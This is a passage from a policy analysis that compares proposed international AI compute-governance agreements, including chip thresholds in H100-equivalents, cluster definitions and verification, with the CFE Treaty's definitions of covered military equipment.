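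The owner of a covered cluster could keep it, but only in a declared facility and under monitoring, at first with inspectors on site. Unlike the CFE Treaty, the draft does not limit how many of the covered items a country may own, although it lets the coalition limit annual chip production. Its main prohibition is on training runs of more than 10^24 operations.

That prohibition partly explains the choice of 16. Sixteen H100s working with 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the point at which a training run requires approval, and about two years to reach 10^24. They cost around $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals owned that many. The drafters thought the threshold might have to be lowered to eight, although they expected even 16 to be difficult to enforce.

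### One cluster in H100-equivalents

Suppose a university laboratory has eight H100s and 24 older A100s in one room, each with 80 gigabytes of memory (the laboratory is invented).

| Chips | Number | TPP of each | Total TPP | Total memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 8 | 15,824 | 126,592 | 640 GB |
| A100 | 24 | 4,992 | 119,808 | 1,920 GB |
| Whole cluster | 32 | | 246,400 | 2,560 GB |
| In H100-equivalents | | | 15.6 | 32 |

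The laboratory's cluster is just under the speed threshold, since 246,400 ÷ 15,824 is about 15.6. But it has twice the permitted memory, so the laboratory would have to declare it. The drafters added the memory test to stop people from spreading a prohibited training run over many small clusters.

A parallel version of the draft, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the dangers of superintelligence, defines a cluster by computing capacity alone. Under Article II of that version, the laboratory could keep its chips unmonitored.

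The H100 is only a convenient unit. CNAS, a Washington think tank, counts in H200-equivalents when it estimates how much computing power China could buy under the January 2026 export rule (CNAS 2026). The H200 is as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so it counts as one H100-equivalent by speed and almost 1.8 by memory.

### Other ways to define covered hardware

Other proposals set a much higher chip threshold or none at all. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only four specified thresholds for computing. One of the four limits the total operations in a training run but not the speed of the hardware. The other three are the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, all from 2025. The conversions in the last column assume 16-bit operations.

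| Proposal | Monitoring or licensing starts at | Prohibition starts at | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No hardware limit | 16 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 operations per second | 10^19 operations per second | About 100 and 10,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^18 operations per second | 10^20 operations per second | About 1,000 and 100,000 |

Aguirre's licensing threshold is more than 60 times as high as the monitoring threshold in the draft agreement. A state might therefore have to declare a small university cluster under the draft agreement, but under Aguirre's proposal it could ignore anything smaller than a sizable data center.

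*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI chip purely by function, as one that efficiently performs the operations needed to develop or run AI, and gives the H100 as an example. This is enough for a study of verification methods, but an inspector could not use it to decide a doubtful case because it does not specify how efficient a chip has to be.

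States could also start with data centers instead of individual chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests registering data centers that draw more than 1 megawatt, enough for about 1,000 H100s, even if they contain no AI chips yet. Regulators could measure power more easily than chip performance, but a power threshold would also cover many data centers that have nothing to do with AI. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, between 1,325 and 30,000 data centers worldwide exceed 1 megawatt.

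Two proposals from November 2026 focus on how chips are used. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want AI companies to record the hours that each type of chip spends on research, customer service and other work, so that auditors could check whether a company had slowed its research as promised. The method still needs a way to convert hours on different chips into one unit, and a complete list of the company's chips. Without that list, a company could do prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors, as Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*.

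### Descriptions, lists and updates

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for nearly every article of their draft, mostly from nuclear and chemical arms control, but they do not mention the CFE Treaty. For numerical limits they cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the displacement of warships. They offer these precedents as evidence that such rules are feasible, but not as evidence that the rules would work for AI.

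Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also draws on nuclear treaties. The Arms Control Association's *The CFE Treaty Is Dead* presents the CFE definitions as a possible model for a ceasefire in Ukraine, not for an AI agreement. The drafters of the AI agreement therefore did not make the comparisons that follow, although their draft has several of the same problems.

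One problem is how to combine a description with a number. The CFE Treaty left it unclear whether the general description of a tank took precedence over the measurements. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips. They explain that what matters is whether an owner could configure the chips for AI and whether the total exceeds the threshold. But the proposed article itself refers to what a chip's designers primarily intended.

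Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, for example, runs on general-purpose processors. It is a covered cluster if the words "every supercomputer" are decisive, but Japan could argue that it contains no AI chips. The commentary would give Japan's opponents only limited support because it does not bind the parties. The White House analysis, which was also non-binding, gave similarly limited support to those who wanted to count a tank with a 60 mm gun.

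The draft has no equivalent of the Protocol on Existing Types. The nearest precedent it cites is the Washington Naval Treaty, which named the ships that each navy had to scrap. A list of chip models could be fairly short, and a type rule would stop makers from escaping it with slower versions. Suppose a company has 100 H20s, the slowed-down relative of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, each with 96 gigabytes of memory. The result depends on how the parties count them:

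| Method | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| By speed | 15 |
| By memory | 120 |
| By a type rule that counts every version of the H100 as one H100 | 100 |

Only the count by speed would leave these chips unmonitored. The type rule would overstate the H20's speed almost sevenfold, but under it a chipmaker would gain nothing by disabling part of a processor. Since the memory test already covers the H20, a type rule would matter most for a version with less memory as well as less speed.

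A formula is still the better main rule for chips, because makers bring out new models every year or two and the CFE parties took more than five years to begin updating their list. A formula applies to a new chip as soon as someone knows its specifications. An AI agreement could also include a list of common models, so that inspectors would not have to repeat the calculation for them.

The draft would also allow much faster updates than the CFE Treaty, whose Joint Consultative Group could revise the lists without ratification but needed every party's consent. A technical body would propose changes to the thresholds, and only members of an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, could veto them. In an emergency, the technical body's director could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered, for up to 30 days without the council's approval.

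Even formal amendments would take effect once the council agreed. Other parties could suggest changes but not block them. That solves the problem of a single party obstructing changes, but it has a considerable drawback, since a government with a cluster of 12 H100s might have to declare it after a decision in which it had no vote. The drafters expect other countries to join for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they suggest sanctions as a possible inducement.

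The parties to an AI agreement would probably also need this power to change the threshold itself. Updates to the CFE lists were meant to add new models and correct errors, while the 75 mm and 100 mm thresholds stayed the same.

### Gaming cards, disabled chips and serial numbers

Gaming cards are the closest AI equivalent to the treaty's look-alikes, because they often share a design with data center chips. The draft counts graphics processors as AI chips and treats chips in the same place as a cluster. Nvidia's RTX 4090 has about a third of the H100's processing performance, so 48 of them exceed the draft's threshold. Read literally, the draft would require an internet café with 50 top-end gaming computers to move them to a declared facility.

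The drafters surely did not intend this, since they chose a threshold meant to spare hobbyists. They could borrow from the CFE Treaty and create a class of chips that owners must report but may keep where they are. The parallel is imperfect because a look-alike vehicle had no room for an infantry squad, whereas a gaming card can do AI work without modification. Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze consumer graphics cards or whether someone could use them to violate an agreement.

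The draft is stricter about chips with disabled functions than the CFE Treaty was about trainer aircraft. The technical body could restrict the links between chips, their speed, their memory bandwidth or the numerical formats they use. For example, slow links can let chips run an existing model but make it impractical to train a new one. Restricted chips would still be monitored, and even a broken chip would count as a working one until the technical body certified its destruction. Similarly, the CFE Treaty still counted an Apache helicopter as an attack helicopter if its missiles were removed.

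This strictness is sensible because an owner might reverse a software restriction quickly and without visible traces. Scher and colleagues think that current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners bypass monitoring. Replacing fast network cables with slow ones would be more like cutting the weapon wiring in a trainer aircraft, since an inspector could see the result. Scher and Thiergart also describe a device that inspectors could attach to existing AI hardware to check compliance without exposing private data, but engineers would first have to build its components.

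The draft relies heavily on serial numbers, as the CFE procedure for converted helicopters did. Each party would register the location, type, quantity and network connections of the chips in its covered clusters, with serial numbers "where available". It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A serial number can show that a chip is the same one inspectors saw last time, but not what its current settings are. Opening the server would not help much, whereas an inspector who opened a panel on a converted helicopter could at least see that the missile wiring was gone.

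### Where the comparison breaks down

CFE inspectors could check a gun's caliber with a tape measure. A physical test could sometimes distinguish even weapons that looked the same. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which were identical on the outside. The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The paper argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen.

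That argument is about AI systems, and chips are easier because a laboratory can test their speed. But the answer depends on the numerical format. According to published specifications, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chip can perform about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones:

- By 16-bit speed, it is 2,500 ÷ 989 = about 2.5 H100-equivalents.
- By TPP, it is (15,000 × 4) ÷ 15,824 = about 3.8 H100-equivalents.

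The draft defines an H100-equivalent by both measures. They agree for the H100 itself, but the draft doesn't specify which one applies when they differ. It also refers to a cluster's "effective" capacity but calculates it from theoretical peak performance, as the export controls do. The parties could choose one of the two measures, but they would probably still have to accept theoretical figures.

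The CFE Treaty counted each tank as one tank regardless of how many others stood beside it, but the draft agreement covers chips according to the size of the cluster they belong to. Under the draft, 16 H100s in a building are outside the main rules, but if the owner adds one more, all 17 become a covered cluster. An owner could also split 160 H100s evenly among ten distant buildings and connect them by slow links. The draft forbids splitting up clusters to evade the rules, and the ten sites would still form one cluster if they worked together. To enforce this, inspectors would need to know what ten unmonitored sites were doing.

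*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) treats splitting one training run across several firms or countries as a separate problem from finding a secret cluster. Someone has to decide how to add up the parts and who is responsible for them. On export controls, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) similarly urged the Commerce Department to consider chips' combined performance in large networks as well as their individual specifications.

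The largest difference is that better software can make existing chips more dangerous. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls to a third each year. To keep the same level of ability out of reach of unmonitored chips, the threshold would have to fall at the same rate:

| Years after the agreement | Threshold in H100-equivalents |
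|---|---|
| 0 | 16 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

After three years, a single H100 would exceed the threshold. Under the CFE Treaty, a state that designed a better small gun would still have had to build the guns and mount them on vehicles, which took years and was visible to others. By contrast, a new training method could be used on every existing chip as soon as its inventors published it.

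### Can a hardware threshold last?

Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden chips would be the first problem to defeat a falling threshold. Satellites can reliably find data centers with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-meter container. The size that satellites can reliably detect is more than 600 times the draft's threshold of 16.

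Governments would therefore have to find small clusters through sales records, mandatory reports and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, but around a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a small fraction of those would be enough to build many clusters above 16 H100-equivalents.

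They are more optimistic about new chips. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, even if the threshold fell. If this tracking worked, states would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues would start that search with clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day and allow two years to reach the smallest clusters.

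Daley doubts that training compute can serve as a permanent measure of danger, because models can gain new abilities by reasoning for longer when they answer, without another training run. Better inspections would not fix this problem. He still defends the measure for the near term, because a large training run needs so many chips and so much power that others can notice it before the model is finished. He expects the parties to change what they monitor as the technology changes.

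He also warns that opponents could use every hypothetical way of cheating as proof that an agreement is unverifiable. The CFE parties accepted some visible gaps, such as MT-LBs whose seats an army could put back, because a large violation would have taken time and organization. That reasoning would apply to AI only if a small hidden cluster could not do much harm, and better algorithms would increase the harm it could do.

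Scher and colleagues address this by proposing to restrict research as well as hardware. Their draft would ban work on more efficient training methods and AI chips, and the technical body would test permitted models to see whether the thresholds had become too high. They concede that without these restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous. They are unsure whether anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

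This answer is consistent, but it makes the chip threshold depend on a ban that is much harder to verify. The drafters acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware might be enough to make an important discovery. Progress can also come in jumps; by one estimate the drafters cite, one invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed for training about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years of average progress. If a similar advance became public, the parties would have to lower the threshold from 16 H100-equivalents to about two.
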